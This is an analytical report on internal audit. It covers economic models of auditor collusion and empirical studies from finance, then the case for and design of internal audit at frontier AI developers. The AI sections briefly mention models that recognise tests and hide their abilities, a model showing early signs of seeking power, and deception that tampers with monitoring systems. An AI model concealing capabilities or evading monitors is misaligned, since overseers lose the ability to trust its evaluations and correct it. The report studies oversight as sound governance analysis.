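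Outside auditors normally rely on internal audit for only part of their testing. Suppose this reliance makes the outside auditor miss a share *r* of the weaknesses it would otherwise catch, and there is a chance *c* that managers have captured internal audit. The average share of weaknesses that escape is then 10% × (1 + *c*) × (1 + *r*). With a 20% chance of capture and *r* at 50%, 18% escape, which is only slightly better than having no internal audit. If *r* rises to two-thirds, the benefit disappears. This assumes that the outside auditor cannot tell a captured team from an honest one, although the PCAOB's questions about objectivity are meant to help it do so.

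### When the checks fail together

The general formula uses conditional probabilities. Let *M*, *I* and *E* stand for management, internal audit and the external auditor each missing a weakness. Then:

*P*(escape) = *P*(*M*) × *P*(*I* | *M*) × *P*(*E* | *M* and *I*)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the external auditor misses a weakness that the other two have missed. In the first example, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Capture raises the second term to 1, and complete reliance raises the third to 1.

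Honest checkers who do their own tests can also miss the same weaknesses, because some are harder to see than others. Suppose that 20 of the 40 weaknesses that management missed are hard to find and 20 are easy, and that internal audit and the outside auditor each miss 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. Each alone would find half of the 40. But internal audit leaves 18 hard weaknesses and two easy ones, and the outside auditor then misses about 16 of those 20. As a result, 16.4% of all weaknesses go undetected, compared with 10% if the two checkers' misses were independent.

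At the software company, the hard weaknesses might involve side letters that salespeople keep out of the contract files. Management, internal audit and the accounting firm could all compare those files with the ledger and find nothing wrong. A fourth team that read the files would add little, but one auditor who asked customers to confirm their terms might find the letters. Managers can also make several checks fail at once by controlling the evidence, as they did at WorldCom.

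### The manager, the insider and the outsider

The calculation takes the chance of capture as given. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, asked when a manager would gain from bribing an auditor to stay silent, and what the owners could do about it.

In the model, shareholders hire a manager who knows something they do not, such as how productive the business can be. The software company's sales director, for example, might know that the market is easy this year. The director can claim that it is hard, get a low target and meet it with little effort. Economists call the gain from such private knowledge an information rent. Shareholders can use an auditor's report to set the manager's pay, but the auditor's information is imperfect and the manager may bribe the auditor to change the report.

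In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, an internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager, while an external auditor costs money but never colludes. They showed that the best contract may call for random external audits. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, points out that the internal auditor in this model still gathers the information, and the external auditor is there to keep the internal auditor honest.

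A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how random visits can do this. Suppose the sales director gains $300,000 by lying about the market and pays a $100,000 penalty if anyone proves the lie. The internal auditor knows the truth. An outsider checks a fraction *y* of the reports that favour the director, and always discovers the truth when checking. If the auditor hides the truth and the outsider discovers it, the auditor loses a career worth $1.2 million.

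A truthful report would cost the director the $300,000 gain and the $100,000 penalty. If *y* is the chance that an outside auditor checks a favourable report, the director would pay up to $400,000 × (1 − *y*) for a false one, which only helps if it goes unchecked. The internal auditor would want at least $1.2 million × *y* to cover the risk of being caught. When *y* is above 25%, the internal auditor wants more than the director will pay, so there is no bribe. If an outside audit costs $80,000, checking a quarter of the favourable reports costs an average of $20,000 per favourable report.

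Kofman and Lawarrée found that punishing the manager more harshly raises the bribe the manager may offer. In the simple example, if the director's penalty rises from $100,000 to $900,000, the outsider must check half of the favourable reports instead of a quarter. A higher penalty still makes lying less attractive to a director who expects an honest auditor. But owners who want an honest auditor may do better to raise the auditor's penalty. If the auditor's penalty were $3.6 million and the director's were $100,000, the outsider would need to check only one report in ten.

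The bribe can be a good performance review or the promise of a job in finance, neither of which leaves the kind of trace that a payment does.

### What the result depends on

Kofman and Lawarrée found that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. The case for random outside audits also assumes that the outside auditor cannot be corrupted, and Andersen's work for Enron gives some reason to doubt that. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), they dropped this assumption and asked how two corruptible auditors could police each other.

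Simply outbidding the bribe does not help the owner. If the director gains $300,000 by lying, the director will pay the auditor up to $300,000. The owner must offer as much for an honest report, and so pays the auditor everything the owner saves by getting it.

When two auditors report at the same time, the director has to bribe both and can offer each at most $150,000. The owner promises slightly more than that to an auditor who exposes the other's lie, and threatens the liar with a slightly larger penalty. Each auditor then does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, because the truth earns the reward if the other lies and avoids the penalty if the other is honest. Both therefore report honestly, and the owner never has to pay the reward.

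This works only if the auditors cannot talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they play the same game repeatedly. Internal auditors and accounting firms talk all year and often work together for many years, so the result does not transfer easily to them. Kofman and Lawarrée also studied a cheaper version in which the owner only sometimes sends a second auditor. Under reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, this version stops collusion only if the owner sometimes tells the second auditor that they are second, and the manager does not know whether the owner has done so. A second auditor who knows that the first has taken a bribe can earn the reward for exposing it, and will demand a larger bribe to stay silent than the manager can afford.

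An auditor also saves a company's owner less when a manager can easily repay the auditor for hiding evidence. Suzuki (2011), in *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing*, assumed that a secret favour costing the manager $1 is worth only *k* dollars to the auditor, where *k* is less than 1. The auditor finds proof with probability *p* and can hide it but not forge it. The owner then pays an average of (1 − *p* + *pk*) times the manager's information rent. If the rent is $300,000, *p* is 60% and *k* is 0.5, the owner pays $210,000 and saves $90,000, less the cost of employing the auditor. If favours keep their full value, the owner saves nothing. Rules that stop internal auditors from moving straight into departments they have audited make favours harder to deliver, and so reduce *k*.

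Kessler (2000), in *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies*, found that the possibility of collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the auditor can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. In Suzuki's model the auditor cannot forge evidence either, yet collusion is still costly. Kessler's auditor observes the manager's effort, while Suzuki's observes the manager's ability. A board should therefore not treat any one of these results as a precise rule for its own company.

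The owner must also be willing to keep paying for audits. If everyone behaves honestly because they expect an audit, the owner has a reason to skip it, which gives people a reason to lie again. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that when owners cannot commit to auditing and the auditor is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud do not make auditing worthwhile. They derived a demand for independent external audits from this problem. A law that requires an audit every year provides part of that commitment.

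Eliminating capture may also cost more than it is worth. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarrée considered an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To stop bribery, the owner has to reward every auditor for refusing bribes, even the honest ones who would have refused anyway. Allowing dishonest auditors to take bribes saves that money but weakens the deterrent.

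Auditors may have reasons to overlook problems even if nobody offers them anything to do so. Will's model compares an employee who investigates a problem with an equally competent outsider. The employee is the better choice when the solution would also benefit employees, and the outsider is better when it would hurt them. At a software company, for example, an insider may work hard to find out that customers want a different product but be slow to find out that the company has too many staff. This result depends on the evidence being verifiable. If it is not, the insider does at least as well as the outsider.

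Directors can make auditors work harder by being well informed themselves. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models someone who depends on an audit, has some private information and can check the auditor's work. The better that information is, the more likely the auditor is to be penalized for a careless clean report, so the auditor puts in more effort. For instance, a director who hears from a customer about a side letter has a reason to reopen a clean audit of sales. In the layered calculation, the auditor's extra effort would lower internal audit's miss rate without adding another layer.

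### Fewer weaknesses, or fewer found?

Researchers compare companies with better and worse internal audit on outcomes that outsiders can see, such as the number of material weaknesses that companies disclose under section 404. They cannot measure the escape rate directly because they cannot count the weaknesses that everyone missed.

Lin and colleagues (2011) studied 214 companies. Companies disclosed fewer material weaknesses if their internal auditors were better educated, built quality checks into their fieldwork, audited activities related to financial reporting and followed up on whether known problems were fixed. Lin and colleagues thought some of this work prevented weaknesses. But companies disclosed more material weaknesses if their internal auditors graded their audits or coordinated with the outside auditor, which Lin and colleagues interpreted as better detection.

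Both interpretations are plausible, but the number of disclosures alone cannot confirm them. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies with strong internal audit have a material weakness, and eight of them find and disclose it. Of 100 companies with weak internal audit, 20 have one, and only eight find and disclose it. Each group discloses eight weaknesses, but two remain hidden in the first group and 12 in the second. If the companies with weak internal audit had found and disclosed only four, they would have looked healthier than those with strong internal audit.

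Rice and Weber (2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. More than half of the weaknesses therefore went unreported despite both self-assessment and outside audit, which is worse than any case in the layered calculation. These companies are not typical, however, since each had an error serious enough to correct.

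The same ambiguity affects research on fraud. Schuett cites Coram, Ferguson and Moroney (2008) as evidence that internal audit improves fraud prevention. They found that organisations in Australia and New Zealand with an internal audit function were more likely to detect and report fraud than those without. This is better evidence of detection than of prevention. Researchers have therefore counted both more reported fraud and fewer reported weaknesses in internal audit's favour. Either reading may be right, but internal audit's effect is hard to test from reports alone if a rise and a fall both count as support.

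Investors can learn something about a company's accounts from the control weaknesses it discloses. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* found that companies reporting control deficiencies had accounting adjustments that deviated further from normal levels, in both directions, than those of other companies. When the outside auditor confirmed that a company had repaired its controls, the quality of these adjustments improved. Preventing or repairing weaknesses therefore seems worthwhile, though it is hard to tell from disclosures how much internal audit contributes.

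### Earnings management and misconduct

Other researchers have looked for signs of earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profit look the way managers want. They often measure it with abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that does not match cash received or paid, such as a sale that the customer has not yet paid for. A statistical model predicts each company's normal accruals, and the difference between actual and predicted accruals is abnormal. If the software company has $8 million of accruals and the model predicts $5 million, its abnormal accruals are $3 million. Managers may have inflated profit, but the company may also have made an honest mistake or signed a large contract in December.

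*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) scored internal audit functions on six features drawn from the auditing standard that later became AS 2605. The features included training, certification and whether internal audit reported to the audit committee. Companies with higher scores had more moderate abnormal accruals. They were also less likely to meet or barely beat analysts' forecasts, which is another suspicious pattern in profits.

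Because control deficiencies are associated with both unusually high and unusually low accruals, part of the link between internal audit and accruals may come from fewer mistakes rather than more honest managers. Investors benefit either way, but catching errors does not require an internal auditor to challenge the finance chief. The result on analysts' forecasts is more suggestive of restraint on managers, since random errors would not usually leave earnings just above a target.

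Evidence from other countries is less consistent. The Malaysian study *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found that companies with better internal audit had higher abnormal accruals, the opposite of what its authors expected. This could be because companies with difficult accounts invest more in internal audit. The study also examined whether board quality affected the relationship between internal audit and accruals.

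Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested whether internal audit needs both competence and independence to improve financial reporting. Their measures included abnormal accruals, and they studied a period after the PCAOB had introduced Auditing Standard No. 5. They found that the two qualities mattered in combination. This makes sense because internal auditors can inform the board of a problem only if they are competent enough to find it and independent enough to report it.

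They also had a better measure of independence. Earlier researchers commonly recorded only whether internal audit formally reported to the audit committee, and in a previous survey, 96% of audit heads said it did. Because nearly every company gives the same answer, this measure cannot distinguish independent functions from captured ones, and a study that relies on it may miss even a large effect of independence.

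Ege's 2013 dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found that executive misconduct was less common at companies with better internal audit, even after accounting for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the outside auditor. The study, which became a journal article in 2015, counted as misconduct credible allegations that executives had intentionally broken the law, for example through fraud or bribery. It drew these allegations from SEC and Department of Justice enforcement actions and from settled shareholder lawsuits. The sample contained 1,398 company-years from 617 companies between 2000 and 2009.

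Ege could only count misconduct that came to light. If good internal auditors expose more of it, their true deterrent effect could be larger than the measured one. But they might also help a company deal with misconduct quietly before a regulator or shareholder notices, which would give the company a cleaner public record even if its executives were no more honest.

### Better auditors or better companies

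Companies choose how much to spend on internal audit, and the same directors who pay for a strong team may also hire honest executives and insist on careful accounting. In *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, Ge and McVay (2005) examined 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness. They found that poor control was usually associated with too few resources for accounting controls. A company that underfunds its accounting department may well underfund internal audit too.

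Another invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 80 of 100 well-run companies have strong internal audit, but only 20 of 100 badly run ones do. Misconduct occurs at 2% of the well-run companies and 10% of the badly run ones, and internal audit has no effect on it. Companies with strong internal audit would still have a misconduct rate of 3.6%, compared with 8.4% for the rest, so internal audit would appear to have cut misconduct by more than half.

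Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of similar size, profitability and governance, as Ege did for governance. But they have no good measure of whether the chief executive wants to hear bad news, which could affect both the quality of internal audit and the chance of fraud. Following the same company before and after it improved its internal audit would help, but Ege's sample averages just over two years per company, which makes this difficult.

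Much of the data also comes from voluntary participants. Ege, like Prawitt and colleagues, used companies that chose to join an IIA benchmarking survey. *Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021) draws on 115 replies to a questionnaire posted to heads of internal audit in the UK. An audit head who is proud of the department may be more likely to reply, and may also judge it generously. If captured teams rarely answer, the studies mostly compare good functions with slightly less good ones and provide little evidence about the worst.

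These studies make it likely that competent and independent internal audit improves financial reporting somewhat, but they do not support any particular miss rate in the layered calculation. They do not show how often an outside auditor finds a weakness that internal audit missed. Most research since Sarbanes-Oxley has looked at only two of a company's monitors at a time, often the audit committee and the outside auditor.

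The SEC's May 2026 proposal could provide better evidence if adopted. It would exempt companies just below $2 billion in public float from outside attestation, but not similar companies just above that threshold. Researchers could compare how often each group later has to correct its accounts, and test whether losing the attestation does less damage where internal audit is strong. Corrections would be a better measure than disclosed weaknesses, because a company that stops looking for weaknesses will disclose fewer of them.

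## The argument that frontier AI developers need internal audit

The research on finance suggests that competent and independent internal auditors improve a company's accounts somewhat. Schuett argues that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, should use internal audit for a different purpose, to guard against the harm their models could do to people outside the company. His argument appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2024.

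### The argument in five premises

Schuett does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. The board of a frontier AI developer must oversee severe risks.
2. The directors depend on executives for information about those risks.
3. Evaluations and safeguards can fail without anyone noticing, and staff have reasons to read the results favourably.
4. A function that is independent of management can find such failures and tell the board.
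5. No existing body at these companies does this.

He concludes that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function. The conclusion also depends on two assumptions not in the list: that the benefits are worth the cost, and that no other kind of auditor could do the job better.

The severe risks include models helping criminals break into computer systems or explaining how to obtain a biological weapon. Schuett gives several reasons why developers struggle to control these risks. New abilities can appear unexpectedly when a company trains a larger model, and may go unnoticed until long after release. Users can get around a model's restrictions. Other developers often reproduce a popular model within a year or two, perhaps with fewer safeguards, and someone may steal the original. Developers also have little history from which to estimate how likely or bad the harm would be.

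Boards already have a formal role in managing these risks. Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that specify which capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the board overrule management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes. But non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear.

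A safety team might report that a new model cannot help anyone break into computer systems. Schuett describes four ways such a result could mislead the board. The team might not have tested for the relevant ability. The model might behave differently with real users than in the laboratory. The testers may have built the model themselves and want it released. Most tests record only what a model does, so a model that recognised a test could hide its abilities. Some developers use a separate team or hire outsiders for the final tests, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not reveal hidden abilities.

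Staff may also judge safeguards too favorably. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind committed each company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff have a strong reason to find the safeguards adequate.

There is some evidence that developers' own checks miss problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. These cases show that a second group of testers can be useful, but they do not show how often developers miss serious faults.

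The claim that no existing body does this work depends on the date. In 2024 Schuett wrote, based on public information, that developers did not seem to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee, though they might have such structures under other names. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) still reported little evidence that anyone gave assurance about developers' governance or their compliance with safety frameworks. The gap may be closing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. However, a monitoring team that answers to management would not be internal audit.

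### What the auditors would do

Schuett expects, first, that internal auditors would find risk management practices that do not work. In the break-in example, they could examine how the safety team chose its tests and use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to find out what other developers test for. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would help the company judge how far to trust its tests. They could hire outsiders to attack the company's systems and look for weaknesses. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether the company follows its own safety framework.

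His suggestion that internal auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased readings fits badly with their independence. In the three lines model, challenging a decision before managers make it is second-line work. An auditor who helps the safety team interpret test results cannot later judge the release independently. Auditors could avoid this problem by observing the discussions and reporting on them without taking part.

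The second benefit is a better-informed board. The safety team might tell directors that the risk of break-ins is low, and internal audit might then tell them that the team tested an earlier version of the model than the one the company plans to release. The directors could then ask for new tests.

Internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the internal auditors, who do not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Sensitive details would stay inside the company. Schuett accepts that this is not a typical role for internal audit. It also works only if employees trust the auditors, and some at WorldCom did not.

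### What experts thought in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at these companies. Respondents rated 50 statements, one of which was that developers should have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. With this, 51.0% strongly agreed, 35.3% somewhat agreed and 5.9% disagreed.

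The survey's statement on internal audit averaged 1.29 on a scale from −2 to 2, slightly below the average of 1.39 for all 50 statements. It averaged 1.12 among respondents at AI companies and 1.73 among academics, although company respondents rated the list as a whole more favourably than academics did. The groups were small, and the difference on internal audit was not statistically significant.

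Support for outside audits of models before release was 98%, but 86.5% of those who answered wanted outsiders to audit governance, almost the same as the 86.3% who supported internal audit. The survey therefore does not show that experts preferred outsiders to internal auditors for checking how a company makes decisions.

Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves and thought the sample probably leaned towards people they knew. They did not ask for reasons, and they suspected that keeping the statements abstract had raised agreement. The replies also predate the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are better evidence of opinion in 2023 than of what would work now.

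### Is it worth the delay?

Someone could accept all five premises and still think that internal audit would slow development too much. Schuett agrees that it would cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessments. Correcting them might have taken weeks or months more. Delays matter more when releases are frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, so a month-long audit before each would take up more than a quarter of the interval.

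He replies that a delay can be in the developer's own interest. Google's parent company, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because an audit of risk management might not have caught a chatbot's factual error. But the underlying point is sound within limits, which a hypothetical calculation can show.

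Suppose an audit delays a release by two weeks, which costs the developer $100 million. A serious flaw would cost the developer $2 billion and people outside it another $8 billion. If the audit lowers the chance of that harm by three percentage points, it saves the developer an average of $60 million, less than the delay costs. Including the losses to people outside, the average saving is $300 million. A developer that considers only its own losses would skip this audit, even though the audit would benefit society overall (unless customers lose a great deal by waiting).

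Competition makes this worse, because a developer that accepts delays may lose business to rivals that do not. Schuett therefore does not want to rely on voluntary adoption and thinks regulation, perhaps including an internal audit requirement, will eventually be necessary. Developers can also limit the delay. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits of a model's abilities directly hold up releases, while audits of governance mostly add procedures and reports. The objection is much weaker for an auditor who checks between releases whether staff follow the safety framework.

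### Can internal auditors find the failures?

There are three objections to the fourth premise, that an independent function can find failures and report them. The oldest is that management will capture the function. Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence internal audit, and that staying independent is a constant struggle. He also expects commercial pressure on auditors to rush, and notes that executives may see little reason to support a function the law does not require.

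Share ownership is a further problem for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts on frontier AI own part of a frontier AI company. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice, so an internal auditor who used to be one of the company's researchers may have savings that depend on the next release. Paying auditors only in cash would not remove the shares they already own.

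Schuett proposes countering capture by adding outside auditors, independent red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. These help only if they do their own tests instead of relying on the captured team.

The second objection is that few auditors can judge a model evaluation. Someone who can trace a sale through a ledger may be unable to tell whether a model failed a hacking test because it lacked the skill or because the testers gave it poor instructions. Schuett says that few candidates seem to know both AI and internal audit. He suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and use AI tools to help both.

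The shortage matters less for some kinds of audit. Gomez and colleagues think that audits of models need scarce safety specialists, but that ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring. An auditor with no background in AI research could, for example, check whether the company removes former employees' access to unreleased models. Governance audits need even less special knowledge. The systems around a model also become more important as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to help build a weapon, its developer can no longer rely on the model's weakness for safety and depends instead on filters, monitoring and keeping the model from being stolen.

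The third objection is that internal auditors have no settled standard to audit against, comparable to COSO's framework in finance. Schuett wrote in 2024 that audit methods for frontier AI did not yet exist and that new ones might quickly become outdated. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found no generally accepted criteria that were detailed enough, and no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before an old audit becomes invalid. An auditor who finds that a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests has no threshold, like materiality in finance, for judging whether that is serious.

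Auditors can begin with the company's own safety framework. If the company promises there to run a certain test before every release, they can check whether staff ran it. But a company can pass this kind of audit easily by promising very little. Internal auditors would then have to tell the board that the framework is too weak, and without an outside standard, management could dismiss that as just their opinion.

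Internal audit's history suggests that it can be useful before a standard exists. According to Gomez and colleagues, the profession dates from the 1930s, about six decades before COSO published its framework in 1992. In those decades, auditors could tell a board that a control did not work without measuring it against a national standard. A shared standard matters more to outsiders, who need to compare companies and cannot question the auditor.

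### Would outside auditors be more credible?

Another objection is that boards need independent information but should not get it from the company's own employees. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

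They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead readers about the rest of the company. The main product may be well protected while employees use a riskier model internally. A developer may also change a filter after the audit, or combine safe components into an unsafe system.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors take on trust:

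| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, interviews and partial access to a model's workings | Sloppy work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
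| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

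Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought a few assessments had already reached AAL-1, including the research organisation METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

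In a footnote, they acknowledge that internal auditors have some independence from product teams but consider them, "on their own", not independent enough to provide credible assurance. That is a fair judgement if the assurance is for customers, insurers or governments. These outsiders have no power over a developer's internal auditors and little reason to trust a favourable report. The board, however, can appoint the head of internal audit, question the team and ask for more work. Schuett is mainly concerned with what the board knows, so the two proposals are compatible.

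The objection has more force because the board would also receive the outside auditors' full report, which might leave internal audit little to add. At AAL-1, however, the outside auditors examine one system for a short time and take the company's statements largely at face value. An internal auditor who works there all year is better placed to notice that employees use a riskier model, or that staff skip a test when they are in a hurry. If a developer ever reached AAL-3, outside auditors could examine anything for years and do much of this themselves, so the case for internal audit is strongest while outside audits are still shallow.

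Outside auditors have their own problems with independence. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hope for more work, and that too few people are qualified. They want new ways to pay auditors and an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. In *Schellman CEO*, an article on the White House accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in how this market develops. Their concern is still reasonable. Until someone inspects the outside auditors' work, a developer's board has to judge the quality of an outside audit itself, and internal auditors could help.

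### A founder the board will not overrule

Better information protects people only if someone acts on it. If internal audit finds half of a developer's serious flaws and the board forces management to fix a fifth of those, the board gets 10% of the flaws fixed. Finding 80% of the flaws would raise that figure to only 16%, while a board that acted on 80% of the reports would raise it to 40%. Managers may fix other flaws as soon as auditors point them out, so internal audit can do some good even under a weak board. But an auditor alone will probably not stop a founder who is determined to release a model.

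In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Directors reportedly felt he had withheld information and lied to them. After criticism inside the company and a public outcry, Altman returned and some directors had to resign. Schuett uses the case to show how much can depend on what a board knows, though he says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

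The case also supports the objection. The directors had the formal power to remove Altman and used it, but they could not make the decision last. Written findings from internal auditors might have helped them persuade employees and investors, or the employees might have backed Altman anyway.

Some founders control enough votes to replace directors who oppose them. Some boards could overrule the founder but share the founder's confidence. In either case, an accurate audit report would not by itself stop a release. But it would leave a record that an outside auditor or regulator could later request, and directors could not claim that nobody had warned them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the directors, so it could also respond to a board that ignored a warning, but only if it learned of the warning.

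### What carries over from finance

Part-time directors at an AI company depend on executives in much the same way as those at a bank, because they are no better able to check what they hear. Staff also have similar reasons to read results favourably, since a researcher who wants a release is in much the same position as a salesperson who wants a commission. The same safeguards for auditors' independence should therefore apply at AI companies, and managers could probably get around them in the same ways.

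The board's duty to oversee severe risks carries over less well from finance to AI. False accounts mainly hurt investors, and the board answers to them. A dangerous model may hurt people who have no say in the company, so well-informed directors could still accept a risk that those people would reject. Evidence from finance cannot show whether AI companies' boards would act if they learned of such a risk.

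It also takes evidence from AI developers to show how often evaluations and safeguards fail unnoticed, and whether internal auditors could find the failures. Auditors' success in finding accounting errors is little evidence that they could spot a badly designed test of a model's hacking skills. A developer could gather better evidence by planting faults, such as removing a tool the model needs from one evaluation or leaving a former employee's access open, and seeing whether the auditors notice. Finding out whether developers still lack an internal audit function requires looking at each company.

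## How internal audit of AI safety could be set up

Schuett argued that frontier AI developers need internal audit, but left open how to set it up and what the auditors would do day to day. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues took up these questions by considering four choices: what the auditors examine, who does the work, how often they audit and what information they may see. They reasoned mostly from professional standards and cases in other industries, and did not test any arrangement at an AI developer.

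### What to audit

Auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it, or the company's decisions about it. Gomez and colleagues rated the options as follows:

| Subject of the audit | Example question | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the safety tests show what it can really do? | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring detect misuse? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
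| The company's decisions | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |

Findings about a model become outdated fastest because users keep discovering new ways to misuse it and the developer keeps changing it. Findings about access controls and monitoring systems last longer because these change only when the company decides to change them. Repeating the model tests takes up the time of scarce specialists and may delay a release. The extra burden could be smaller than the table suggests, since many developers already have outsiders test their models before release.

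These ratings are judgements, and the one in the last row is the most doubtful. Gomez and colleagues think companies rarely change who has the authority to decide. But they also note that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and such growth creates new teams that may not follow the old procedures.

Auditing decisions takes little work, but auditors who look only at decisions can miss technical failures. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and hackers exploited them. A company can therefore have good paperwork and poor security, although one case doesn't show how common this is.

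Gomez and colleagues would therefore combine the three, starting from a risk and tracing how it could cause harm. For example, criminals might use a model for a large cyberattack. The developer could prevent such an attack when it tests the model, decides on the release, or monitors use afterwards. Each of these points could be audited, and the chief audit executive proposes the ones where the most risk remains.

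### Who does the work

An in-house team knows the company and can follow up on fixes for years. Sensitive material stays within the company's security systems. But outsiders may not trust the team's findings, and if it recruits from the safety team, its auditors may have to judge controls they helped design.

An outside firm can start quickly with established methods and may look more independent. But it has to learn how the company works, may hope to sell it other services, and needs access to sensitive information. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This confirms that outsiders bring some risk, but it does not show how many of the third parties were auditors or how often an audit leads to a leak.

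Gomez and colleagues prefer a middle course, in which the company employs a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive can use the specialists' skills without showing them the most sensitive records. The specialists can come from several firms. Homewood and colleagues rate the largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and low on AI, and rate evaluation firms such as METR the other way round. However, responsibility can become unclear when several organisations contribute to one finding.

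This preference rests mainly on argument. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. This shows that a young company can change its arrangement, but not which arrangement found more faults. In an experiment by Glover, Prawitt and Wood, external auditors relied more on outsourced teams than on in-house ones when risk was high. That is some evidence that outsiders are more credible, though it comes from accounting.

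### How often to audit

Updating the audit plan mostly takes the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. A year can be too long, as two Anthropic reports from 2025 show. In August, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model. In November, it reported that a state-sponsored group had left most of the work to AI.

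Repeating the audits themselves takes much more work. Companies typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Suppose, using invented rates, that an audit of a model has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each month because something changes, and an audit of the release procedure has a 2% chance. After a year, the model audit would have a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of still being valid, and the procedure audit a 78% chance. Quarterly audits would keep the figure for the model at about 73% or higher. But Gomez and colleagues allot 100 working days to an audit of dangerous-capability tests in their sample plan, so four a year would occupy nearly two full-time auditors. The safety team would also have to answer the auditors' questions each time. Good estimates of the real monthly rates would help a board more than general advice about how often to audit.

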